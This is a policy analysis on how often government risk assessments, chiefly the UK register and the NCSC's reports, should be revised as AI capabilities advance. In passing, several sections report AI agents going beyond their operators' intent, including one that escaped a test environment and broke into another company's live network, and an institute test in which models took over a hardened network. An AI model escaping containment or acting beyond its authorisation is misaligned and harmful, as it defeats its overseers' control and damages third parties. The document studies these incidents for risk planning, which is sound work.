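The earlier rule for seeing a danger in time was that the window must be at least as long as the lead time, the revision cycle and the publication delay together. That rule assumes the assessors already know about the danger. If they learn of it from new evidence, a second condition applies:

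time between the evidence and the danger ≥ lead time + revision cycle + publication delay

This condition does not depend on the length of the window. Suppose an assessment has a ten-year cycle, publication takes one year and a safeguard takes five years to build. The first rule then requires a window of at least 16 years, and the American assessment has one of 30. The second rule is certain to be met only if the evidence appears at least 16 years before the danger. Evidence of climate change appeared that early, but that much warning seems very unlikely for AI, where specialists have had to revise forecasts within weeks.

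A hypothetical example shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose evidence appears in mid-2027 that a new kind of AI-enabled attack will become possible in January 2033. The safeguard takes three years, and the government starts work on it as soon as a published assessment includes the danger. For simplicity, assume that officials publish each assessment immediately.

| Window | Revision cycle | First assessment to include the danger | Safeguard ready |
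|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | Every January | January 2032 | January 2035, two years late |
| Five years | Every January | January 2029 | January 2032, one year early |
| Fifteen years | Every January | January 2028 | January 2031, two years early |
| Fifteen years | Every four years, next in July 2029 | July 2029 | July 2032, six months early |
| Thirty years | Every ten years, next in December 2033 | December 2033 | December 2036, almost four years late |

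The thirty-year window does worst, because the assessment first mentions the attack eleven months after it becomes possible. If the same evidence had been available in 2023, the thirty-year assessment would have included the danger nine years before it began, earlier than any of the others could. Long windows with slow cycles are good for dangers that people already understand.

A slow assessment cycle matters less for measures that can be put in place quickly, because governments can take emergency action without waiting for the next edition. The US suspended foreign access to two AI models in June 2026 without relying on a ten-yearly report. Safeguards that need years of funding depend more on formal assessments, because somebody has to justify the money to a finance ministry long before the danger is visible.

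Slow revision also stops a government from starting and cancelling programmes with every swing in forecasts such as those on Metaculus. But officials can avoid this without waiting a decade to revise the assessment if they update the estimate every year and change the programme only when the score changes.

An assessment with a long window can still be updated often. Shell, one of the Royal Academy of Engineering's case studies, has energy and climate scenarios that run as far as 2100, and it added short-term ones when Covid-19 arrived. The Lords committee likewise paired its longer windows with annual reassessment. The main obstacle is that a thorough assessment takes workshops, literature reviews and outside experts, and an office will not want to repeat all this for 26 risks every year. Updating only the AI entry would be much less work, but both governments have so far kept AI on the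 same schedule as the many slower risks in the same document.

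## Continuous revision of the whole register, and what limits it

Since the January 2025 edition of the UK's register, officials have kept the classified NSRA behind it under **rolling review**, revising entries for acute risks one by one as evidence arrives instead of reissuing the whole assessment on a set date. This lets them reassess cyber attacks several times a year and earthquakes much less often.

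Under the old method, officials used 25,000 pieces of data for the last full assessment, finished in autumn 2022, according to the Cabinet Office. Nobody could repeat that much work each time a company released a new AI model.

### What "dynamic" has meant so far

In March 2023 the UK government said that the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) was now under rolling review, but almost two years passed before a public edition reflected the change. In January 2025 it announced a "dynamic assessment process" that let officials update risks "as frequently as needed", and described the new register as the first wave of updates.

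Each lead department still reassesses its own risks. In a progress report on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) described one round of updates in early 2025 and another that began in June. Groups of experts challenged the first round on human welfare, behaviour, security and essential services, and officials recruited economists and specialists in vulnerable people for the second. At least in 2025, then, the "dynamic" process updated risks in batches every few months. The Cabinet Office was also testing an online platform for departments to edit their entries directly.

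The scoring method changes more slowly than the scores. A review of the method began in late 2025, partly to consider using several scenarios for each risk, and the Cabinet Office will start applying the lessons in 2027.

| Document | Who can read it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| NSRA | Central government and local resilience forums | Rolling review, with rounds of updates in early 2025 and from June 2025 |
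| NRR | Everyone | Editions in January 2025 and July 2026 |
| Chronic Risks Analysis | Everyone | July 2025; next edition by 2029 |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had asked how rolling review of the NSRA would keep the public register "equally dynamic", but so far it has not done so. If officials revised an entry in autumn 2025, a water company or charity without access to the NSRA could not have read the new version until the following July. The government could have published a new edition sooner, with its annual statement to Parliament on risk and resilience. It published an action plan and the Chronic Risks Analysis with the July 2025 statement, but no new register.

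Classification also makes it hard to judge how well the process works. The 2025 edition lists changes to 11 of its 89 risks since August 2023. Most were edits to scenarios, and only three scores changed: conventional attacks on infrastructure were rated less likely, disruption to oil trade routes more likely, and African swine fever more damaging. Officials may have reassessed many other risks and confirmed the old scores, but there would be no public record of this. Outsiders also cannot see how often officials review an entry, what evidence prompts a review, or whether a score rose and fell again between editions.

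### What changed between January 2025 and July 2026

The 2026 edition changed more. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), it contains seven new risks, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The other additions are:

- digital resilience failure
- disruption to data infrastructure
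- interference in the democratic process
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

(That makes eight, so the official count presumably counts two of them as one.) Officials also removed disruption to Russian gas supplies, because the UK now relies on them less.

AI played some part in this. The Cabinet Office says it added the three cyber scenarios amid "a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence", and some of the new scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. But several additions also respond to past incidents. The water scenario reflects reported attacks on the water sector, and the digital resilience failure scenario reflects the IT outage of July 2024. Such incidents are good evidence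 for a register, but they give no warning of abilities that AI systems have only just acquired.

Rolling review can also correct old mistakes. The impact score for a failure of water infrastructure rose from 1, the lowest possible, in January 2025 to 5 in July 2026, because further analysis had found much greater effects on essential services than officials expected. On the register's scale for deaths, a 1 means eight or fewer and a 5 means more than a thousand. An error that large could easily matter more than the real change in the risk over those 18 months.

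None of the additions is an AI scenario, and the UK government still classes AI as a chronic risk rather than an acute one. AI can therefore affect the register only through the scores of other risks, above all cyber attacks.

Both editions give the combined entry for cyber attacks a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3. In the 18 months between them, the tasks that AI agents could complete grew from about an hour of skilled work to around twelve. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, according to the government's AI Security Institute. That rate gives a twelvefold increase over the same 18 months.

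The unchanged score may still be right. A score of 4 covers likelihoods from 5% to 25%, so the likelihood could have risen fourfold, from 6% to 24%, without changing the score. The entry averages several scenarios, which can hide a rise in one of them, and the mix may have changed when officials added new ones. Defences may also have improved as fast as attacks. Readers of the public register cannot tell which of these happened, although each would need a very different response.

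The best safeguard against overlooking AI is departments' duty to consider chronic risks whenever they update their acute ones. But officials publish very little of the resulting evidence. The only evidence in the guide to the 2026 register is its short example about automated cyber attacks.

The duty also depends on up-to-date information about AI, but the official guide refers risk owners to the Chronic Risks Analysis, whose evidence on AI is mostly outdated. A department could update its entry every few months and still rely on an account of AI that leaves out agents. Specialists at the AI Security Institute could fill the gap, but only if the department asks them.

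### The government's separate AI risk register

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the government whether the next edition of the National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, wrote in reply that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which covered "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK" and included loss of control. He did not say whether the National Risk Register would include it.

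The people who write a dedicated AI register know the subject, and they don't have to divide AI into acute and chronic risks or fit it into a matrix designed for hazards such as floods. The register may also be easier to revise than an assessment that involves every department. But Jarvis gave no likelihoods, assessment window or revision cycle, and he did not explain how the findings reach departments that own other risks.

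That link matters because a change in the NSRA has consequences elsewhere in government. If a risk's impact rises substantially, officials make it a priority for national exercises. Jarvis described no similar arrangement for the AI risk register, so a worrying change there might not lead to any preparation outside the department.

In July, soon after his answer and a week after the new national register came out, Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged the department with the business department and returned digital policy to the culture department (*Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, Civil Service World, 2026). In September, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that ministers had still not settled where parts of the old department would go. The AI register may have moved to the Cabinet Office, from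 which Narayan now makes statements as AI minister, but his September statement does not mention it.

That statement came eight weeks after the 2026 register. It describes several cases over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, including one that broke out of an isolated test environment. All happened during testing or development, and Narayan said existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented them. These cases are weak evidence that a national emergency is close. But a department deciding whether loss of control deserves an acute entry would want to consider them, and under the old system it might have had to wait years for the next full assessment to do so.

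### How often is a revision worth its cost?

Rolling review leaves officials to decide when to reopen each entry. They can see what that decision depends on with a simple model, which uses essentially the same formula that shops use to decide how often to restock.

Suppose that reviewing an entry costs C. On the day officials finish, the entry is accurate and causes no losses. As it goes out of date, people make worse decisions, and the yearly rate of loss rises by k each year. If officials review the entry every T years, the loss rate climbs from zero to kT and then drops back to zero, so on average it is kT/2. Adding the cost of reviews gives

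average yearly cost = C/T + kT/2

Waiting longer makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2C/k)

The figures below are hypothetical. Each review costs 100 units of any currency, and k is 50 for a slowly changing risk and 800 for a quickly changing one.

| Time between reviews | Yearly cost, slow risk (k = 50) | Yearly cost, fast risk (k = 800) |
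|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,202 | 1,233 |
| 3 months | 406 | 500 |
| 6 months | 213 | **400** |
| 1 year | 125 | 500 |
| 2 years | **100** | 850 |
| 4 years | 125 | 1,625 |

The best interval is two years for the slow risk and six months for the fast one. The fast risk goes out of date 16 times as quickly but needs only four times as many reviews, because the best review frequency rises with the square root of the speed at which a risk goes out of date. Reviewing the fast risk every month costs more than reviewing it every two years. Officials don't need to find the exact interval, since one half or twice as long raises the cost by only a quarter.

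In this model, if the best revision interval was 18 months, doubling k shortens it to about 13 months. The earlier calculation cut it to 9 months when the pace of AI progress doubled. The model's interval is longer because reviews cost money, which makes it worth tolerating somewhat more change between them.

Separate schedules also lower the total cost in the model. For a register with nine slow risks and one fast one, the best interval for reviewing all ten together is about 15 months, at a total yearly cost of 1,581. Reviewing each risk on its own schedule reduces the cost to 1,300. Some of that saving would disappear in practice, because it is cheaper to convene an expert panel for several risks at once.

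Cutting the cost of a review also makes frequent updates more worthwhile. If a review of the fast risk cost 25 instead of 100, the best interval would fall from six months to three. An online platform and standing groups of experts should both lower the cost, because officials don't have to start from scratch each time.

Several of the assumptions are weak. Losses probably don't rise in a straight line for AI. If capability grows exponentially, an entry may be nearly harmless in its first few months and badly misleading after two years, so long intervals are worse than the table suggests. Evidence also arrives unevenly, when a model is released or a serious incident occurs, and no fixed interval accounts for that.

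In the model, each review also makes the entry perfectly accurate, and readers see it at once. In reality, the 2026 register came out long after some of the work behind it was done, and new evidence can be misleading. An official who followed the Metaculus forecast for general AI through its recent swings would have revised an entry twice, with the second revision undoing the first.

Most importantly, k measures losses from bad decisions, so it depends on whether anyone would decide differently. Even if AI changes dramatically, k is zero for a reader who would do the same thing regardless. Some local planners may be in this position, because the government plans for consequences that many emergencies share. A forum with a plan to distribute bottled water can use it whether a burst main or an AI-assisted attack cuts off the supply. An updated likelihood might change the plan's priority, but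 not much of its content.

### How much revision can users absorb?

A revision of the national register also creates work for local resilience forums, which have to update their own registers and then check their plans and training against them. The official guide links to County Durham and Darlington's register, which is dated 2024–2026. Two new national editions appeared in those years. In the guide's examples of local priorities, only Gloucestershire and Nottinghamshire mention cyber security, and none mentions AI.

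If each revision of the fast risk costs its users 300 in total, on top of the 100 that officials spend, the best interval doubles to a year. Officials could sensibly review the classified entry every six months but ask outside planners to act on changes once a year. The forums can already read the NSRA, so the government would have to tell them which changes can wait.

Checking whether the forums are prepared takes even longer than revising a register. The government began a pilot assessment of local capabilities in September 2024, covering evacuation, community resilience and coordination. It needed three more rounds in 2025 and 2026 to cover the rest, including cyber attacks, telecoms failures and the loss of water supplies. If the national scenarios had changed every month, the later rounds would have tested forums against different assumptions from the earlier ones, and officials could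 not have compared the results.

National exercises are slower still. Exercise PEGASUS, a pandemic exercise and the largest of its kind in the UK, took place in autumn 2025. Its early findings fed into a strategy in March 2026, and officials were aiming to publish the full report in winter 2026. The government plans one exercise of this size each year from 2026 to 2030. Even if each of these five exercises covered a different risk, officials would have to test most of the register's risks in smaller exercises.

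Programmes with large budgets are the hardest to change. The energy sector's cyber security strategy, published in June 2026, sets out four years of work. The £1.83 billion network of biosecurity centres will take years to build, and builders can't redesign a laboratory each time the risk score for a biological attack changes.

This is a good argument against replanning every month, but a weaker one against reassessing risks every month, because users don't have to respond to every update. Under rolling review, a forum could receive a short note about one changed entry instead of a new edition with 95 risks and scenarios, and a programme manager could look at the accumulated changes once a year when setting the next budget. Outdated plans also have drawbacks. Before the present revision, the government had last updated its "War Books", the classified plans for a national crisis, in 2004.

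The government has begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot that considers a broader range of scenarios alongside the country's ability to respond to them. This approach would make planners less dependent on each new score. If a response works across many versions of a cyber attack, planners need to change it less often when AI makes one version more likely. The approach is less useful if AI changes the emergency itself. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

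### Cheap steps that can follow an early warning

Even when users cannot change their main plans, an early warning can justify smaller measures. Suppose a hospital could spend £20,000 rehearsing how to work without its computers, and that this would save £1 million if a cyber attack came within two years. The rehearsal is worth paying for if the chance of such an attack is above 2%. A backup system that costs £400,000 and saves the same amount would be worth buying only if the chance were above 40%.

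Now suppose officials raise the likelihood from 0.8% to 4%, which moves the score from 2 to 3. The expected saving rises from £8,000 to £40,000. The hospital should now hold the rehearsal, although it still shouldn't buy the backup system. If it heard about the change a year later, it would spend that year less prepared than it could have been for a modest sum. (These figures are invented as well.)

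The government has already taken some quick steps on AI. In August 2026, a month after the register came out, the National Cyber Security Centre published practical advice on using AI agents securely. The Cabinet Office says two government pilots used advanced AI to help find and fix more than a thousand potential security weaknesses in public systems. Setting up a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents will take longer. Narayan told Parliament that the team is one of two programmes that share £115 million.

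Cyber specialists can issue such advice without waiting for the risk register. A revised entry is more useful to people who don't follow AI, such as the managers of a hospital, a water company or a council's care services, because it gives them a reason to act and a scenario to rehearse. But their time is limited too. If every small change in AI brought a new warning, these managers would soon stop reading the warnings, and the hospital would have to decide whether to spend its next £20,000 on another cyber rehearsal or on preparing for a heatwave.

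An existing programme can sometimes take in new information at little extra cost. In 2027 the government will hold its largest home defence exercise in decades, to test how ministers and officials respond to hybrid attacks, which can combine cyber attacks with physical sabotage. If officials learn of a new AI-assisted method of attack before they settle the scenario, adding it should be much cheaper than organising a separate exercise.

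## Short-cycle assessments devoted to AI

Governments can update their view of AI between editions of their risk registers. Specialists can assess AI separately from risks such as floods and epidemics, and publish again once the technology has changed. British intelligence analysts have assessed AI's effect on cyber attacks in this way since January 2024. An international group of scientists does the same for general-purpose AI as a whole, and in 2025 the United Nations set up a panel with a similar task.

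### Three assessments of AI and cyber attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on cyber attacks. On 24 January 2024 it published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the next two years, the same window the NSRA uses for malicious risks. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed on 7 May 2025. The latest in the series, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out in autumn 2026 and looks ahead to 2028.

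The NCSC's assessments were published about 15 and 18 months apart. Over nearly the same period, editions of the public risk register came out 17 and 18 months apart, so the specialist assessments have hardly been more frequent. But the NCSC has replaced each assessment before the period it covered ended, which the government failed to do with the malicious risks in the 2023 register.

The analysts combine secret intelligence with material from industry, academic research and public sources. They use the same fixed probability terms as the government's 2023 paper on generative AI. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, "highly likely" means 80–90% and "almost certain" means 95% or more.

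In 2024 they also drew up a grid of three kinds of attacker and five stages of an attack, and estimated how much AI would help in each case over two years. Novices would get significant help with phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files) but none with lateral movement (spreading from one machine to the next inside a network). This is more useful to a hospital's IT manager than a likelihood score of 4, because it shows which defences AI will put under pressure first.

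The 2024 grid depended on the large assumption that there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" before the end of the period it covered. The NCSC added that this assumption needed regular review, since a breakthrough could change how attackers write malware and find unknown flaws. The analysts excluded transformative AI explicitly, so any reader could dispute the choice. In the 2025 assessment, the NCSC dropped the assumption and wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which is hard to plan around but was probably a better description of the next two years.

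The agency also updates its views between formal assessments. *Five Eyes Agencies Urge Leaders to Strengthen Cyber Resilience in AI Era* (Edwards, 2026) summarises a joint statement of 22 June 2026 in which the heads of the British, American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies said they expected frontier AI to transform both attack and defence within months. The NCSC's most recent formal assessment was then 13 months old and much calmer in tone, so an official who consulted only the formal series would have missed the change.

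### How the judgements held up

Readers can check the first two assessments against several accounts from late 2026. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, based *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) on a literature review, interviews with officials and researchers, and a meeting of experts over several days. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) reports the British incident figures for the year to August 2026. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists the main cases in which AI carried out most of an attack by itself, though the consultancy works in cyber security and has an interest in making the threat sound serious.

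The remaining evidence is a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in, then told three OpenAI models to take control of the company's research systems. The models had access to the network but no login details. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the two newest models succeeded in all 23 runs that finished. The third, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded, although all three models came out between July and November 2026.

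| Assessment | Judgement | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Serious incidents in the UK rose, then fell | Unclear |
| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI are unlikely before 2025 | The first large spying campaign run mostly by AI came to light in autumn 2025 | Held |
| January 2024 | Novices will almost certainly gain a lot in simple operations such as targeted phishing | In February 2026 a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack on weak passwords | Broadly held |
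| January 2024 | Help with malware and lateral movement will highly likely go only to attackers who are already capable | Anthropic attributed the 2025 spying campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group | Held |
| May 2025 | AI will highly likely improve existing techniques rather than create new kinds of attack | Most successful attacks still used known flaws, stolen passwords and deception | Held so far |
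| May 2025 | Attackers will almost certainly exploit newly disclosed flaws even faster | The NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes within hours, not days | Probably held |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | In July 2026 a model escaped a test and broke into another company's live network | In doubt |
| May 2025 | In the near term only highly capable states can use AI's full potential in advanced operations | In AISI's test, a typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 | In doubt |

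The judgement about volume was among the most confident and is the hardest to check. The NCSC counted 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024, 204 in the following year and, as Constantin reports, 80 in the year to August 2026. The count includes only attacks that came to the agency's attention and that it classed as serious, so the fall does not by itself show that the forecast was wrong. Without AI, the total might have been lower still. Testing a claim about AI's contribution would require an estimate of how many attacks would have happened without it, and the NCSC never explained how it would make one.

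Better evidence supports the narrower claim about phishing. In a separate paper, GAO cites an academic study that found generative AI could reduce the cost of a phishing attack by more than 95%. An attacker with a fixed budget could then send at least twenty times as many messages, although better email filters might stop most of them.

The evidence on the forecast about full automation is mixed. In the 2025 spying campaign, people still made the critical decisions, as the NCSC expected. But in the July 2026 case, according to Booz Allen, the model discovered new flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another company without anyone telling it to. It is debatable whether the break-in counts as an attack, since nobody intended it, but in technical terms the model did what the analysts had thought was unlikely before 2027.

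AISI's result has more caveats. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A company with people monitoring its systems around the clock would be harder to attack. But AISI gave the models no human help, which an attacker could provide.

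Even a clear case of a fully automated attack would not prove the NCSC wrong, because if "unlikely" means about 30%, roughly three in ten such events should happen. If perfectly calibrated analysts made ten unrelated judgements of this kind, there would still be about a 15% chance that five or more of the events would occur. It takes dozens of judgements to tell good forecasters from mediocre ones.

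Short windows make it easier to check how accurate an assessment's judgements are, and this advantage is underrated. An agency that makes twenty two-year judgements every 18 months will have a usable track record within a few years. Officials who score rare disasters over five years may never have one, because most of the disasters will not happen whether the scores are right or wrong.

To benefit from this, an agency has to check its old judgements. The NCSC said its 2025 assessment built on the 2024 one, but it did not grade the earlier forecasts there. Some private publishers are more open. The investor Nathan Benaich makes predictions every year and later grades them, as he explains in *The State of AI Report 2026*. When Booz Allen tested newer models, it left its original findings unchanged and put the revised rankings in an addendum, so readers can see what changed. The NCSC could do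 the same with little extra work.

### How quickly the third assessment aged

The NCSC published its annual review on 3 November 2026, around the same time as the third assessment. In it, the agency judged that attackers were more likely to use AI to scale up existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). The same article mentions that, a week earlier, governments and companies had been rushing to fix two critical flaws that AI had helped discover in a programming language used by 70% of the world's websites.

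Four weeks later AISI published its test, in which the models designed experiments, built their own tools and devised new techniques. AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier simulated networks. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. By that standard, the NCSC's own assessment of May 2025 was probably out of date before the end of the period it covered.

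The November judgement may still prove right. Defenders found the flaws in the programming language, AISI's network was a simulation, and criminals have little reason to develop new methods while stolen passwords still work. But the NCSC expects openly available models to match the abilities shown in AISI's test during 2027, because such models trail the best ones by four to six months. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. The judgement is meant to last until 2028, so it depends on attackers choosing not to use abilities that will probably be available to them well before then.

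AISI had the same problem with its test. It spent five months building the network, and the models broke into it the first time they tried. The institute now needs a harder test to measure further progress, and the next generation of models may be released before that test is ready.

### The International AI Safety Report

The most ambitious short-cycle assessment is Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments asked for the series at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts have full discretion over the content.

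The report reviews published research on what AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well safeguards work. It has no assessment window and no likelihood scores, which makes it less useful to someone who needs a number for a risk matrix but easier to update, because new evidence can be added without recalculating a forecast.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, which gives an idea of the work involved.

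The contributors stopped writing the first edition on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced early results for its o3 model, which did far better than earlier models on several difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front describing the results and warning that the risks might be greater than the report suggested, but the chapters still described the situation before o3.

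To cover later developments, the team introduced "key updates", short reports on a few subjects that have changed a lot. It reasoned that AI changes too quickly, sometimes within weeks, for a yearly report to keep up. The first update, in October 2025, covered AI's capabilities and their implications for risk. Another, in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

Without the October update, the newest evidence in the first edition would have been 14 months old when the second edition replaced it. If task length doubles every four months, it grows about 11-fold in that time. With the update, readers waited only about ten months for new information on capabilities, during which task length would have grown about 6-fold. That is still a large change, but a short update is far easier to write than a second full report.

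The second edition describes considerable progress, and *AI Safety* (2026), a post on a legal blog, reproduces some of its main findings. Leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. More of the improvement came from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

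An official could easily misuse the half-hour figure. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out before this edition, was about ten times as long. The two figures are compatible because METR's assumes a 50% success rate, while "reliably" presumably implies a much higher one. Half an hour is the better guide for a company that wants to automate its accounts, and the longer figure is better for an attacker who can tolerate failure.

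The report was also soon out of date. In the month it was published, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the task length of Opus 4.5.

### The United Nations and the climate panel

In 2023 a group that included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed an international panel on AI safety modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC reviews climate research for the world's governments, and is the usual model for such proposals because it has persuaded nearly every government to accept a common account of the science.

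The IPCC's timetable is far too slow for AI. It published its fifth assessment of the physical science in September 2013 and its sixth in August 2021, almost eight years later. Even on the slower trend in METR's data, a doubling every seven months, task length would double more than 13 times in that period. The IPCC also stopped accepting new research for the sixth assessment at the end of January 2021, six months before publication. For climate change, six months of missing research seldom alters the main conclusions. An AI assessment with the same gap would have missed the difference between a model that never got into AISI's network and one that always did.

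Even climate scientists find the IPCC's assessment cycle rather slow. The IPCC publishes special reports between its main assessments, such as the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, and since 2023 a separate group of scientists has updated the most important climate indicators every year.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members included researchers, officials and executives, proposed a much faster schedule in September 2024. It wanted an international scientific panel to publish:

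- a report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties
- a digest of research every three months, mainly on how AI could help with the UN's development goals
- extra reports whenever important new risks emerged

Member states adopted part of this. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel must produce one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do, and present it at a new annual UN meeting on AI governance. Its co-chairs can also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel covers only non-military uses of AI, which seriously limits its usefulness for assessing state cyber attacks.

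The panel has produced only its *Preliminary Report*, so it has no earlier judgements to check and has not yet shown that it can keep to a yearly schedule.

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report overlap a good deal. The UN panel's main advantage is its membership, because every UN member state had a say in creating it, whereas the Safety Report depends on about thirty. The Safety Report has more contributors, more experience and the freedom to publish a key update when it likes. The UN panel could sensibly build on the Safety Report's evidence and concentrate on countries and subjects the report neglects, but the two groups would have to coordinate their timetables.

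### The costs of speed

The IPCC is slow partly because it checks its work so thoroughly. For the physical science part of its sixth assessment, 234 authors responded to more than 78,000 review comments, and government representatives approved the summary line by line. A yearly report on AI cannot do anything similar. The Safety Report saves time by leaving the content to the experts, so governments can advise on it but don't have to agree to every sentence.

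Line-by-line approval does, however, make it hard for a government to dismiss a finding later. A minister who dislikes a conclusion of the Safety Report, by contrast, can say it is only the authors' opinion. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry notes on its page about the 2026 edition, so no government has to respond to it.

With less time for review, assessors also rely more on evidence that other researchers have not examined closely. Much of the best information on AI comes from developers, who choose what to publish. Assessors would struggle to compare it even with another year because, as GAO found, there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence. Two groups using different tests can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

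Frequent reports also rely repeatedly on the same experts. If each of 100 contributors spends four weeks on an edition (an invented but plausible figure), an annual report takes more than eight working years of expert time. An IPCC-style cycle of six years would need about a sixth as much per year. Many of these people also review papers, advise governments and do the research that the reports summarise, so more time spent on reports leaves them less time to study AI.

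Short-cycle assessments take less work when they address a narrower question. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a "rapid expert consultation" on AI and cyber security in 2026, announced in *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks*. It concluded that attackers would probably benefit more in the near term, because AI reduces the time, skill and effort an attack requires, but that investment and coordination could strengthen defences in the long run. People compiling a risk register could use this finding directly, since it concerns the balance between attackers and defenders rather than AI in general. The Safety Report's key updates also save work by covering only a few subjects.

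Frequent assessments can also become repetitive. If two editions in a row reach the same conclusions, busy readers may skip the next one and miss an important change. The key updates partly avoid this because the team chooses their subjects based on what has changed.

### Do the findings reach the national register?

A fast assessment is of limited use to emergency planners unless the people who score national risks read it, and there is some indirect evidence that they do. Tech Monitor reports that when the NCSC's second assessment came out in May 2025, the minister Pat McFadden said, "Today we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", so officials with the right clearance could have read the analysis before the public did. The Cabinet Office also cited the spread of AI as part of the background to the new cyber scenarios in the 2026 register.

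The NCSC's findings also fit the NSRA's method of weighing attackers' intent, capability and targets. In the chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) of its annual review, the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. An official could therefore raise the estimate of capability without changing the estimate of intent.

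The Chronic Risks Analysis is less encouraging. McFadden introduced it two months after launching the NCSC assessment in May 2025, yet its evidence on AI was still mostly outdated. The Safety Report has an even weaker link to national registers. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the office of the report's chair expected the 2026 edition to inform discussions at a summit in India, which is far less direct than informing how a department scores a risk.

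The probabilities are difficult to transfer too. In November 2026 the NCSC judged it highly likely, meaning 80–90%, that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, as Constantin reports. The combined cyber entry in the register has a likelihood of 5–25% over two years. The figures probably differ because the register scores a reasonable worst-case scenario, while the NCSC's judgement would cover even a small attack on a single water company. Before a department could use the NCSC's figure, somebody would have to estimate what share of such attacks would be severe enough to match the scenario.

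Finally, the register and the NCSC's assessments are published on different timetables. When the 2026 register came out in July, the NCSC's latest formal assessment was 14 months old, and its successor arrived a few months too late to be included. Officials can use the new assessment in the classified NSRA straight away. But if the next public edition takes another 18 months, outside planners won't see any effect on the scores until January 2028, when the period the assessment covers will be ending or already over. The government could reduce this problem without publishing more often by printing the date of the AI evidence next to each score that depends on AI. A hospital manager could then tell whether the cyber score reflects models like those in AISI's test.

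## Reviews triggered by capabilities or incidents

In a **triggered review**, officials review an entry when an event or measurement they chose in advance occurs, whatever the date. This would oblige them to update an old score, whereas printing the date of the AI evidence next to the score would only let a hospital manager see that it is old.

A trigger for review needs an indicator that somebody watches, a threshold set in advance, a body with the authority to declare the threshold crossed, and a deadline for the review or action that follows. If any of these is missing, it becomes easy to do nothing. For example, the UK's response to the global IT outage of July 2024 had no public deadline, and the resulting entry took two years to reach the register.

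Suppose the Cabinet Office had set a rule in 2025 that the lead department must rescore cyber attacks within 30 days if the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a model could take over a well-defended test network without human help. AISI published that finding about the start of December 2026, so the new score would be due around New Year. The department could keep the likelihood at between 5% and 25%, but it would have to look at the evidence and record its reasons.

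A trigger prompts a review sooner than a fixed schedule does when the warning comes in the expected form. It works worse when a risk grows through many small changes, or when nobody thought to watch for it. The table compares an 18-month schedule, a trigger with a two-month deadline, and a mix of both.

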